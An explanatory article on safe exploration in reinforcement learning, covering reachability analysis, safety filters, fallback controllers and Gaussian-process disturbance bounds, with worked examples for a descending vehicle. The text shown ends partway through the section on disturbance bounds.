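# Safe exploration in learning: reachability guarantees and intervention by teachers or fallback controllers

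## What safe exploration means and who decides when to intervene

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error in which the safety constraints hold during training as well as afterwards. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm improves its behaviour from the results of its own actions. A bad action in a video game loses some points, but on a physical machine it can wreck the machine or injure someone before the algorithm has learned to avoid it.

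A *state* is a description of the system at one moment, such as a drone's position and speed. The *learner* is the algorithm that proposes actions and improves from experience. At each step, it picks an *action*, such as a level of thrust, the system moves to a new state, and the learner receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. The learner usually looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $E[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In this sum, a crash is only a low reward, measured on the same scale as a slow flight or a wasted battery.

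To find a good policy, the learner must sometimes take actions that do not look best on current evidence. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. It does not distinguish harmless random actions from disastrous ones.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems and judged it arguably the most studied of them. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) divided existing methods into those that change what the learner optimises and those that change how it explores, for instance through a teacher's advice.

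### Safe training and a safe final policy

A learner can crash many times during training and still end up with a safe policy. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, therefore define safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, not only the last one. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning does not ensure safety either during training or in the final policy.

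A common approach is to penalise violations or cap their expected total. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, observe that this assumes the learner becomes safe by experiencing violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recorded whether each method's guarantee covers training or only the policy after convergence. Of the methods they list that learn by live interaction under a cap on expected cost, only DOPE has a guarantee during training, whereas most of the listed methods that impose a constraint at every step have one.

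Training in a simulator avoids the danger of exploration if the simulator is faithful enough, but every difference between the simulator and the world brings back some risk. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, note that neural-network policies are vulnerable to small changes between training and testing conditions, and that such changes are inevitable when a policy moves from a simulated machine to a real one. Human behaviour is even harder to simulate. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, consider accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks, because people change their strategy in response to the machine, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. A simulator therefore reduces the exploration left to do on the real system, but that exploration still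 needs protection.

### Why a learner cannot avoid a failure it has never met

Saunders and colleagues explain the basic difficulty using model-free learners, which estimate the value of actions directly, without predicting their consequences. Without prior knowledge, such a learner avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. A larger penalty does not prevent the first failure, because the learner receives the penalty only after failing.

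Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that the learner can reach every state from every other state and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and studied agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. They proved that, unless the real environment offers near-maximal reward forever, every event either happens to such an agent or becomes permanently unreachable for it, with probability 1. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself.

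In rough outline, the proof supposes that the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, although the occasion for it keeps recurring. There is a computable environment that matches the real one up to the next trial and gives maximal reward forever after. Nothing in the agent's experience rules that environment out, so an agent that must be optimal there too has to try again. It therefore tries everything infinitely often. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

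The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It does not apply to learners with trustworthy prior knowledge or a more modest goal. Cohen and colleagues' agent, for example, leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor.

Access to a mentor is not sufficient by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, modelled a learner whose payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so that the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. They assumed that experience carries over between similar situations. In symbols, if $\mu(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$ and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

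$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

so copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation $x'$ costs little. Even so, in the worst case a learner that queries the mentor less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor itself never would. The outlook changes when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary online learning. Then one algorithm brings both its shortfall against the mentor and its rate of queries to zero as time goes on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn reward: they mostly follow a default algorithm and ask in unfamiliar situations.

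### What any guarantee must draw on

If the learner's own trials cannot keep it safe, it needs another source of safety, starting with a known region where it can begin without danger. A state that is not itself a failure may still lie outside that region. The *constraint set* contains the states the system is allowed to be in, and every state outside it is a failure. The *safe set*, which is usually smaller, contains the states from which some controller can keep the system in the constraint set forever, given the assumed disturbances. A *disturbance* is the part of the system's motion that the known model does not explain.

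Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the gap with a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is inside the constraint set. Braking as hard as gravity pulls, it would need about 100 metres to stop, so it left the safe set long ago. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the formal condition. A set $\Omega$ that contains no failure states is safe if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

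$$f(x,\pi(x),d) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ and every } d \in D,$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $D$ is the *disturbance bound*, the set of values the disturbance is assumed to take. A parked robot satisfies this trivially, and a learner that never leaves the parking space learns nothing. The practical work lies in finding a safe set large enough to be useful.

To explore safely beyond the starting region, a learner needs some source of knowledge about danger, either a model or an overseer. Yang and colleagues call safe exploration "almost impossible" when the environment is completely unknown. They require at least an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for each state and action. If the list always includes the true next state, an action is safe when every state on its list is safe. They also prove that data from inside the region can enlarge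 it only under some assumption of continuity, so that observations at one point limit what can happen nearby. Plaut and colleagues' results on learning with a mentor rely on the same type of assumption, and both approaches are vulnerable to a danger that looks like its harmless neighbours.

An overseer can take the place of the model by recognising danger directly. But Cohen and colleagues warn that a competent mentor may never carry out a particular dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and still fail to see the danger when a learner starts on it. A teacher's good conduct is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the teacher would block bad conduct in time.

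Whoever recognizes a danger must also be able to act on it. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the order to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet but had no access to the controls. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Saunders and colleagues likewise say that a person overseeing a learner can prevent a failure at the last moment only if the environment moves slowly enough and an action that averts the failure still exists.

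### Three strengths of guarantee

Claims of safety differ in strength, and Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank them in three levels. A worst-case guarantee covers every disturbance within the bound. With $x_k$ for the state at step $k$ and $F$ for the set of failures, it reads

$$x_k \notin F \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0 \text{ and all } d_0, d_1, \ldots \in D.$$

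A probabilistic guarantee allows a small chance $\delta$ of failure:

$$P(x_k \notin F \text{ for all } k \ge 0) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability in this formula from Hsu and colleagues covers a whole run, while the version of Brunke and colleagues applies to each step separately. If failures are independent, a 99.9 per cent chance of safety at each step leaves a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner but doubtful for a self-driving car, because a system can fail every time in some rare condition and still count as statistically safe.

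The weakest level limits only an average, typically the expected total of some cost $c$ over a run, $E[\sum_k c(x_k,a_k)] \le \xi$. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which individual runs can exceed a limit that the average meets. One action earns a unit of reward and does a unit of damage, and the learner may repeat it; the other action does neither. The best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times under a strict limit of five units, but takes it with probability 5/6 at each step under an average limit of five. The average damage is then exactly five units, but a short calculation shows that a third of runs exceed five units and about one in fifteen reach fifteen or more.

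A limit on average cost can also bound the probability of failure. Wachi and colleagues show that if each step spent in failure has a cost of 1, the probability of any failure in a run cannot exceed the run's expected total cost. Capping that expected cost at 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of failure to at most 1 in 100 per run. The cap must be well below 1 for this bound to be useful.

A method described as "safe throughout training" may still allow failures during training. Mestres and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that with high probability every policy their method produces during training meets its constraint to within a small margin. The constraint itself may be a probability, such as a collision in no more than 1 per cent of episodes. A thousand training episodes could then include ten collisions on average without violating the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues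 also note that their robot experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the proof. Every guarantee is conditional in this way. Hsu and colleagues describe a guarantee as a list of conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failures, and they reject the common view that it promises absolute safety.

### Who decides when to intervene

However the knowledge of danger comes about, it protects the system only by changing what the system does. An *intervention* blocks or replaces the action that the learner proposed. The *overseer* is whatever decides on interventions, and a *fallback controller* is a controller, designed or computed in advance, that takes over when the overseer intervenes. Together they form a *safety filter* when they check every proposed action before the system carries it out. Cao and colleagues write the usual rule as a switch:

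$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(s,a) > \Delta_{\min} \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the learner's proposal in state $s$, $\Delta$ measures the margin of safety, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest acceptable margin and $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback.

Reachability analysis can determine when a fallback controller should take over from the learner. It calculates which states a system can be driven to, or kept away from, under the worst assumed disturbance. Fisac and colleagues start with an approximate model and bound its error at each state. They then derive a safe set using a value for each state that measures the worst-case margin to failure. The learner can take any action inside the set, but a computed action overrides it at the edge. The safety guarantee holds only if the error bound covers the true disturbance,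 but a looser bound shrinks the safe set and leaves the learner less room to explore.

Other methods leave the choice of when to intervene to a person, a classifier or an existing controller. Early robot experiments worked this way. Fisac and colleagues mention a learning helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over by remote control, and warn that such handovers are themselves prone to accidents. Saunders and colleagues had a person block bad actions in Atari games and then trained a classifier to imitate the blocking. These methods need no equations of motion, so they can be used on tasks that nobody can model, but they depend on the overseer recognising danger. Amodei and colleagues expected that people would have too many exploratory actions to review or too little time to judge each one.

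The learner may also ask for help itself, and García and Fernández distinguish such schemes from those in which the teacher steps in unprompted. Letting the learner ask saves the teacher's time, but it makes the learner partly responsible for overseeing itself. A learner that asks only when a situation looks unfamiliar will not ask about a danger it mistakes for something it has seen before.

Computed and judged interventions differ mainly in emphasis, since a method that computes a safe set also intervenes at the set's edge. Yang and colleagues describe a hybrid method that trains a neural network on recorded data to approximate the safe region, then uses the network to switch between a task policy and a recovery policy. The switch resembles the one in a reachability method, but its reliability depends on how well the recorded data cover the dangers, and such data are often scarce in safety-critical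 tasks.

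## Computing a safe set with reachability analysis

Designers who have even rough equations of motion for a machine can compute its safe set before learning starts, instead of estimating it from recorded failures. The most general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which comes from the theory of differential games, where two opponents steer the same system towards opposite goals. As Bansal, Chen and colleagues explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), the method handles nonlinear dynamics, bounded disturbances and sets of any shape, and engineers have applied it to automatic aircraft landing and aerial refuelling. It assigns every state a *safety value*, the smallest margin to failure under the best control. The safe set contains the states where this value is zero or more.

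### Safety as a game

The calculation starts from a model of how the state changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x,u,d), \qquad u \in U, \quad d \in D(x).$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state $x$, $u$ is the action, $U$ is the set of actions the motors can deliver, and $d$ is the disturbance, which lies within the disturbance bound $D(x)$. For a vehicle that moves only up and down, the state consists of the altitude $h$ and the vertical speed $v$, counted positive upwards:

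$$\dot{h} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a + d.$$

The controller chooses $a$, the net acceleration from thrust and gravity, and $d$ covers effects such as drag, gusts and a weak battery.

A function $l(x)$ describes the constraint set. It is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. The usual choice is the signed distance, which inside the set is the distance to the nearest failure state. For a vehicle that only has to avoid the floor, $l(x) = h$. If it must also avoid a ceiling at 2.8 metres, $l(x)$ is the smaller of $h$ and $2.8 - h$.

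The score of a run is the lowest value that $l$ reaches, $\inf_{t \ge 0} l(x(t))$. If the score is negative, the system left the constraint set at some point. Good performance later cannot make up for a crash, as it could in the learner's sum of rewards.

The controller acts to maximise the score, and the calculation treats the disturbance as an opponent that acts to minimise it. The safety value $V(x)$ is the score from state $x$ when both play as well as they can. At each instant, the disturbance may depend on the action the controller has just chosen, but not on future actions. Bansal and colleagues stress that this advantage does not mean the wind reacts to the controller. The disturbance has the advantage because a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen action. When the disturbance simply adds to the effect of the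 action, as in the vertical model, the order of moves does not change the result.

The score turns the yes-or-no question of whether the vehicle ever crashes into a question of how much margin remains. Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered differential games in the 1950s, called the yes-or-no version a game of kind and the version with a margin a game of degree. According to Hsu and colleagues, he showed that optimal strategies for the game of degree also solve the game of kind. Using a margin makes the problem computable because a numerical method can follow a continuous value from one state to its neighbours.

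### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Suppose first that the game ends at a time $T$, and let $V(x,t)$ be the lowest margin between $t$ and $T$ under optimal play. The lowest margin from now on is either the present margin or the lowest margin after the next short step $\Delta t$, whichever is smaller:

$$V(x,t) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u \in U}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} V\big(x + \Delta t\, f(x,u,d),\; t+\Delta t\big) \Big\}.$$

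For a small step, the value at the next state is approximately $V + \Delta t\,(\partial V/\partial t + \nabla V \cdot f)$, where $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$, the list of its slopes in each state variable. Subtracting $V(x,t)$ from both sides, dividing the second entry by $\Delta t$ and letting the step shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

$$0 = \min\Big\{\, l(x) - V(x,t),\;\; R(x,t) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} \Big\}, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x),$$

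where

$$R(x,t) = \max_{u \in U}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

The term $l(x) - V(x,t)$ is the gap between the current margin and the worst margin over the remaining time. It cannot be negative because the remaining time includes the present. The product $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves, and the maximum and minimum in front of it give $R$, the best rate the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. The derivative $\partial V/\partial t$ accounts for the decrease in remaining time. The smaller of the two entries must be zero, so at each state either the current margin is the worst and $V = l$, or the worst lies ahead and the value stays constant under optimal play.

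The condition at time $T$ states that when no time remains, the margin is simply the present one. A computer starts there and works backwards. As $T$ grows, the value at every safe state settles to a limit $V(x)$ that no longer depends on time, and $\partial V/\partial t$ drops out. The results follow directly:

$$\text{safe set} = \{x : V(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad u^*(x) = \arg\max_{u \in U}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

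The safe action $u^*(x)$ is the one that raises the safety value fastest, or lets it fall most slowly, under the worst disturbance. The same calculation therefore gives both the overseer's test and the fallback controller. The value function can have kinks where it has no gradient, so mathematicians use a generalised solution, called the viscosity solution, which still identifies the correct function.

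Most problems have no closed-form solution. The thesis *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) describes a method that solves the equation on a grid of states. The computer first stores $l$ at every grid point. For each point, it then tries the available actions against the possible disturbances and finds where each pair would move the system after a short step. The new state usually falls between grid points, so the computer interpolates its value from the neighbours. It keeps the value for the best action under the worst disturbance, or $l$ if $l$ is smaller, and repeats the pass until the values stop changing.

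### A descending vehicle

Suppose a vehicle descends at 3 m/s, full thrust gives it 6 m/s² of net upward acceleration, and the disturbance bound is 1.5 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case, the disturbance pushes down throughout and leaves 4.5 m/s² for braking. The vehicle then needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 4.5} = \frac{9}{9} = 1.0 \text{ m}$$

to stop. More generally, with only a floor to avoid, the safety value is

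$$V(h,v) = \begin{cases} h - \dfrac{v^2}{9} & \text{if } v < 0, \\[2mm] h & \text{if } v \ge 0, \end{cases}$$

which is the altitude at which the vehicle would come to rest or, if it is already rising, its present altitude.

This function solves the equation. For a descending vehicle, the slope of $V$ is 1 with respect to altitude and $|v|/4.5$ with respect to velocity. The second slope is positive, so the best action is full thrust and the worst disturbance is the strongest downward push. Under both, $V$ changes at the rate $v + (|v|/4.5) \times 4.5 = 0$, so it stays constant during worst-case braking, as the equation requires. For a rising vehicle, the lowest altitude is the present one, so $V = l$.

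The grid method approximates the same answer. With time steps of 0.1 seconds and no interpolation error, the stored value at an altitude of 1.0 metre and a descent of 3 m/s starts at 1.0. It falls to 0.70 after one pass, 0.445 after two and 0.235 after three, and settles at −0.155 instead of the correct value of zero. The error arises because each step uses the vehicle's starting speed, although the vehicle slows down during the step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the error shrinks to about −0.015. These errors are cautious because they understate the value, but interpolation can overstate it wherever the true function curves upwards between grid points.

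A smaller disturbance bound allows the learner to go lower. With a bound of 0.5 m/s², the worst-case braking is 5.5 m/s², and the vehicle needs only 0.82 metres to stop. But if the true disturbance is 2.5 m/s² downwards, braking is only 3.5 m/s², and a vehicle that starts to brake at 1.0 metre hits the ground at $\sqrt{9 - 2 \times 3.5 \times 1.0} \approx 1.4$ m/s. The table shows the result for several bounds.

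| Disturbance bound | Altitude at which full thrust begins | Outcome if the true disturbance is 2.5 m/s² downwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.82 m | hits the ground at 1.8 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.0 m | hits the ground at 1.4 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 1.29 m | comes to rest exactly at ground level |
| 5 m/s² | 4.5 m | comes to rest 3.2 m above the ground |

If the disturbance bound exceeds 6 m/s², full thrust cannot counter the worst disturbance, which can force even a hovering vehicle to the ground. The safe set is then empty, so the learner is not allowed to fly.

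### Why the system can stay above any level of the safety value

The boundary of the safe set is the surface where $V = 0$, but the controller can also hold the system inside any smaller set $\{x : V(x) \ge \alpha\}$ with $\alpha \ge 0$. Fisac and colleagues prove this from the equation itself. Once the value has settled, $\partial V/\partial t = 0$. Neither entry of the minimum can be negative, so at every safe state

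$$\max_{u \in U}\,\min_{d \in D(x)} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge 0.$$

Some action therefore keeps the value from falling under any disturbance within the bound. The state moves continuously, so it can leave the set only by crossing the surface $V = \alpha$, and applying that action on the surface prevents the crossing. The set also contains no failures, because $l(x) \ge V(x) \ge \alpha \ge 0$ everywhere in it. $V$ can have kinks where its gradient does not exist, so the proof relies on the gradient existing almost everywhere.

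The same conclusion follows from the definition of the game, without gradients. If $V(x) \ge \alpha$, the controller has a strategy that keeps the margin at $\alpha$ or more forever. Every state the system reaches under that strategy also has a value of at least $\alpha$, because the controller can continue the strategy from there.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the descending vehicle brakes half a metre earlier, at a height of 1.5 metres for a descent of 3 m/s. Under the worst disturbance within the bound, it stops half a metre above the ground. This buffer also gives some protection against a bound that is too small. If the true disturbance is 2.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 1.5, the vehicle still stops about 0.2 metres above the ground. But the extra distance needed to brake against the larger disturbance grows with speed, and above about 4 m/s it exceeds the buffer and the vehicle crashes.

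Fisac and colleagues show that if the true disturbance lies within the bound everywhere on the surface $V = \alpha$, taking the safe action there keeps the system inside the set that the surface encloses, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. A partly wrong model can therefore still be used to keep the system safe, provided that an overseer finds a value of $\alpha$ for which the bound holds everywhere on the surface.

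### The least-restrictive rule

Inside the safe set, no single action can cause an immediate failure, since the state must first reach the boundary. The overseer can therefore ignore what the learner does there:

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} \text{the learner's action} & \text{if } V(x) > 0, \\ u^*(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Control engineers call this rule *least restrictive*. Any more permissive rule would allow the system into states from which some disturbance within the bound could force a failure. The rule works with any learning algorithm, and the algorithm needs no information about the rule. Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter of this type, the best policy for the filtered system performs as well as the best policy that is safe without a filter, so the filter reduces performance no more than the safety requirement itself does.

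At the boundary, any action that keeps the value from falling would be enough. But Fisac and colleagues impose $u^*$, the action with the greatest predicted rise in value, because a larger margin gives some protection if the model is wrong.

Early work on online learning used this rule in Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability, a method that wraps the learner in a reachability controller to guard against worst-case disturbances. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, improved the method by letting the disturbance bound vary from state to state, learning it during operation and periodically recomputing the safe set. They used the improved method on a real quadrotor (a four-rotor helicopter) to learn an altitude controller, which outperformed their hand-tuned one. Gillula's (2013) thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online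 machine learning via reachability analysis*, also applied the original method to a quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in view while it learned how that vehicle moved. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, later changed how the bound is learned, because the earlier update had no principled treatment of noise, outliers or states without data.

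A quadrotor flight in Akametalu's thesis closely resembles that of the descending vehicle. The model had two states, altitude and vertical speed, and a disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The learner began with all its control weights at zero, so it first let the quadrotor fall. At the boundary of the safe set, the fallback controller commanded full thrust and stopped the fall a short distance above the floor. Within about a minute, the learner was roughly following its target trajectory, and the quadrotor had not crashed.

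Switching at the boundary also makes control rough. When the learner keeps pushing outwards, control alternates between it and the fallback, and Akametalu observed this chattering near the floor. The safe action is often at the limit of the motors, since $\nabla V \cdot f$ is usually largest at an extreme of the available thrust. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) compute the full set of actions that preserve safety at a given state and, at the boundary, choose the one closest to the original controller's output. This smooths the control signal, but the filter still intervenes only at the boundary.

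### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies only if the system starts inside the safe set and its state is known accurately. If the altitude reading is 10 centimetres too high, the descending vehicle starts braking at 0.9 metres instead of 1.0 and, under the worst assumed disturbance, hits the ground at 0.95 m/s. Akametalu's quadrotor received its position and speed from a laboratory motion-capture system, but few vehicles in the field have one. A designer can allow for sensor error by computing over sets of possible states, but this adds to an already heavy calculation.

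The disturbance bound must cover the true disturbance at least on the boundary where the fallback acts. Akametalu repeated the flight with a bound ten times smaller to test what happens when it does not. Under the ordinary least-restrictive rule, the quadrotor left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice, although the reference trajectory did not lead it out of the constraint set. Such an error can't be detected from the calculation itself, because the bound is one of its inputs.

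The proof also assumes that motion is continuous and that the fallback takes over the instant the state reaches the boundary. Real controllers update at intervals, so the fallback can start late. If the descending vehicle holds its speed of 3 m/s for a tenth of a second past the boundary, it has only 0.7 metres left in which to stop, and under the worst assumed disturbance it hits the ground at 1.6 m/s.

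*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) measured the effect in simulation. A small robot drove at 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four obstacles. Its controller was designed to ignore the obstacles, so safety depended entirely on the filter. The filter had the exact state and model. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the standard rule kept the robot safe in only 5 to 11 of 100 runs, depending on the interval.

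Borquez proposes that the filter take over earlier, at any state from which the worst action and the worst disturbance together could carry the system out of the safe set before the next update. For the descending vehicle with updates every 0.1 seconds, the worst action is to cut the motors. The vehicle could then reach 4.1 m/s and lose 0.36 metres before the next update, so the filter must take over at about 2.25 metres instead of 1.0. In the robot simulation, earlier takeover raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 out of 100. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to the safety value, which still assumes that the fallback can adjust its action continuously, although the real one must wait for each update. Numerical error may also have contributed, since the median collision in these runs was 6 to 16 millimetres deep, less than the 20-millimetre spacing of the grid.

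Hsu and colleagues give a version of the rule for systems that act in steps. It predicts the next state under the proposed action and intervenes if any disturbance within the bound would make that state's safety value negative. This removes the late switch if the safety value is computed from the same step-by-step model. The designer must still check that the system stays safe between steps.

### The cost of the grid

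The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, three need a million and six need a trillion. Storing one number for each of a trillion points takes about eight terabytes, and each pass of the calculation has to try several actions and disturbances at every point. Borquez's robot has only three state variables, two for position and one for heading, but its grid had more than five million points. Akametalu, and separately Hsu and colleagues, put the practical limit at about six state variables.

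The computation required affects safety as well as convenience. A coarser grid saves time but increases the numerical error, and a simpler model must treat whatever it leaves out as part of the disturbance, which then needs a larger bound. Akametalu could use two state variables for a quadrotor only because a separate on-board controller kept the vehicle level. Slow computation also makes it hard to respond when the dynamics change. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai point out that engineers often compute safe sets in advance, assuming perfect knowledge of the dynamics, and that these sets become inaccurate during operation when the dynamics are uncertain. Neural networks can approximate the value function without a grid, but the approximation must then be checked separately.

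### Control barrier functions and predictive filters

A *control barrier function* limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, where the least-restrictive rule waits until it arrives. The designer looks for a smooth function $B(x)$ that is zero or more on some safe set and satisfies

$$\max_{u \in U} \nabla B(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\gamma B(x)$$

there, for a chosen rate $\gamma > 0$. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the learner's among those that meet this limit, which is a quick calculation when the action enters the dynamics linearly. The safety value is itself a barrier function wherever it is smooth, so the descending vehicle can serve as an example. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, a descent of 3 m/s and the worst assumed disturbance, the filter demands a net upward acceleration of at least 1.5 m/s² at 4 metres, 3 at 3 metres, 4.5 at 2 metres and the full 6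 at 1 metre. The intervention is smoother but begins much higher up, so the learner has less freedom near the floor. The main difficulty is finding a valid $B$ without solving the reachability problem first, and Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods work only for restricted classes of system. Where such a function is available, the filter can run on demanding machines: *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes an implementation on the VISTA F-16 jet.

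A *predictive safety filter* checks each proposed action by simulation instead of computing a value function. It simulates the learner's action followed by a fallback controller, and checks that the system reaches a small set known to be safe, such as hovering, without a failure on the way. The system carries out the action if the check succeeds. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and the check at an earlier step has already established that it can bring the system safely to that set from the present state. When the model is uncertain, the simulation has to cover every state that a disturbance within the bound could produce. More elaborate versions search for a new safe plan at each step instead of relying on a fixed fallback, and *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) is a recent application to learned policies. These filters can handle more state variables than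 a grid because they examine only futures that start from the present state, but they have to finish the calculation before the next action is due. They may also intervene too often. If the descending vehicle's fallback used only 3 m/s² of net upward acceleration instead of 6, it would be guaranteed just 1.5 m/s² of braking under the worst disturbance, and the filter would take over at 3 metres instead of 1.0.

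## Bounding the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process

The descending vehicle showed how heavily the safe set depends on the disturbance bound. Fisac and colleagues estimate this bound from the system's motion. They assume that the disturbance is a fixed but unknown function $d(x)$ of the state, so a measurement at one state also gives information about nearby states. Drag and the extra lift near the ground fit this assumption reasonably well. Intermittent gusts violate it, and the method averages them out as measurement noise even though they still push the vehicle. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, which makes old measurements count for less.

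### Measuring the disturbance

When the disturbance simply adds to the modelled motion, subtracting the predicted motion from the observed motion gives a measurement of it. Measurement number $i$ is

$$y_i = \hat{f}_i - g(x_i,u_i),$$

where $\hat{f}_i$ is the observed rate of change of the state and $g(x_i,u_i)$ is the rate that the model predicts for action $u_i$ in state $x_i$. Suppose the vertical vehicle commands a net upward acceleration of 2.0 m/s², and its speed changes from −1.00 to −0.83 m/s in a tenth of a second. The observed acceleration is 1.7 m/s², so the measured disturbance is −0.3 m/s².

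Small sensor errors matter because the calculation divides them by a short time interval. An error of one centimetre per second in each speed reading can shift the result by 0.2 m/s². A longer interval reduces this error but averages the disturbance over all the states the vehicle passes through.

### Gaussian process regression

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its *kernel* $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two states, and so determines how much a measurement at one of them reveals about the other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

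$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation before any data and the *length scale* $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function changes appreciably.

If the mean before any data is zero, then after $t$ measurements the mean and variance at a state $x$ are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

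Here $y$ is the list of measurements, $k_t(x)$ is the list of kernel values between $x$ and each measured state, and $K_t$ is the table of kernel values between every pair of measured states. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is the user's assumed variance for the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the variance is its value before any data minus the amount that the data explain.

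For the single measurement of −0.3 m/s², with $s = 1$ m/s² and a noise standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² (so $\lambda = 0.04$), the formulas give the following estimates in m/s².

| Distance from the measured state | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.67 to 0.10 |
| One length scale | −0.17 | 0.80 | −1.75 to 1.40 |
| Three length scales | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.96 to 1.96 |

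The measured values do not appear in the variance formula, so a reading of −3 m/s² would have narrowed the interval exactly as much as −0.3 did, despite being three standard deviations from what the user expected. The values affect the width only through the kernel's parameters, which Fisac and colleagues refit whenever they recompute the safe set, usually choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Between these updates, a separate check compares new measurements with the old bound. A length scale that is too long is particularly dangerous because it produces narrow intervals at states far from any data.

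### From an interval to a disturbance bound

The disturbance bound at each state is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\hat{D}(x) = [\,\mu_t(x) - z\,\sigma_t(x),\; \mu_t(x) + z\,\sigma_t(x)\,].$$

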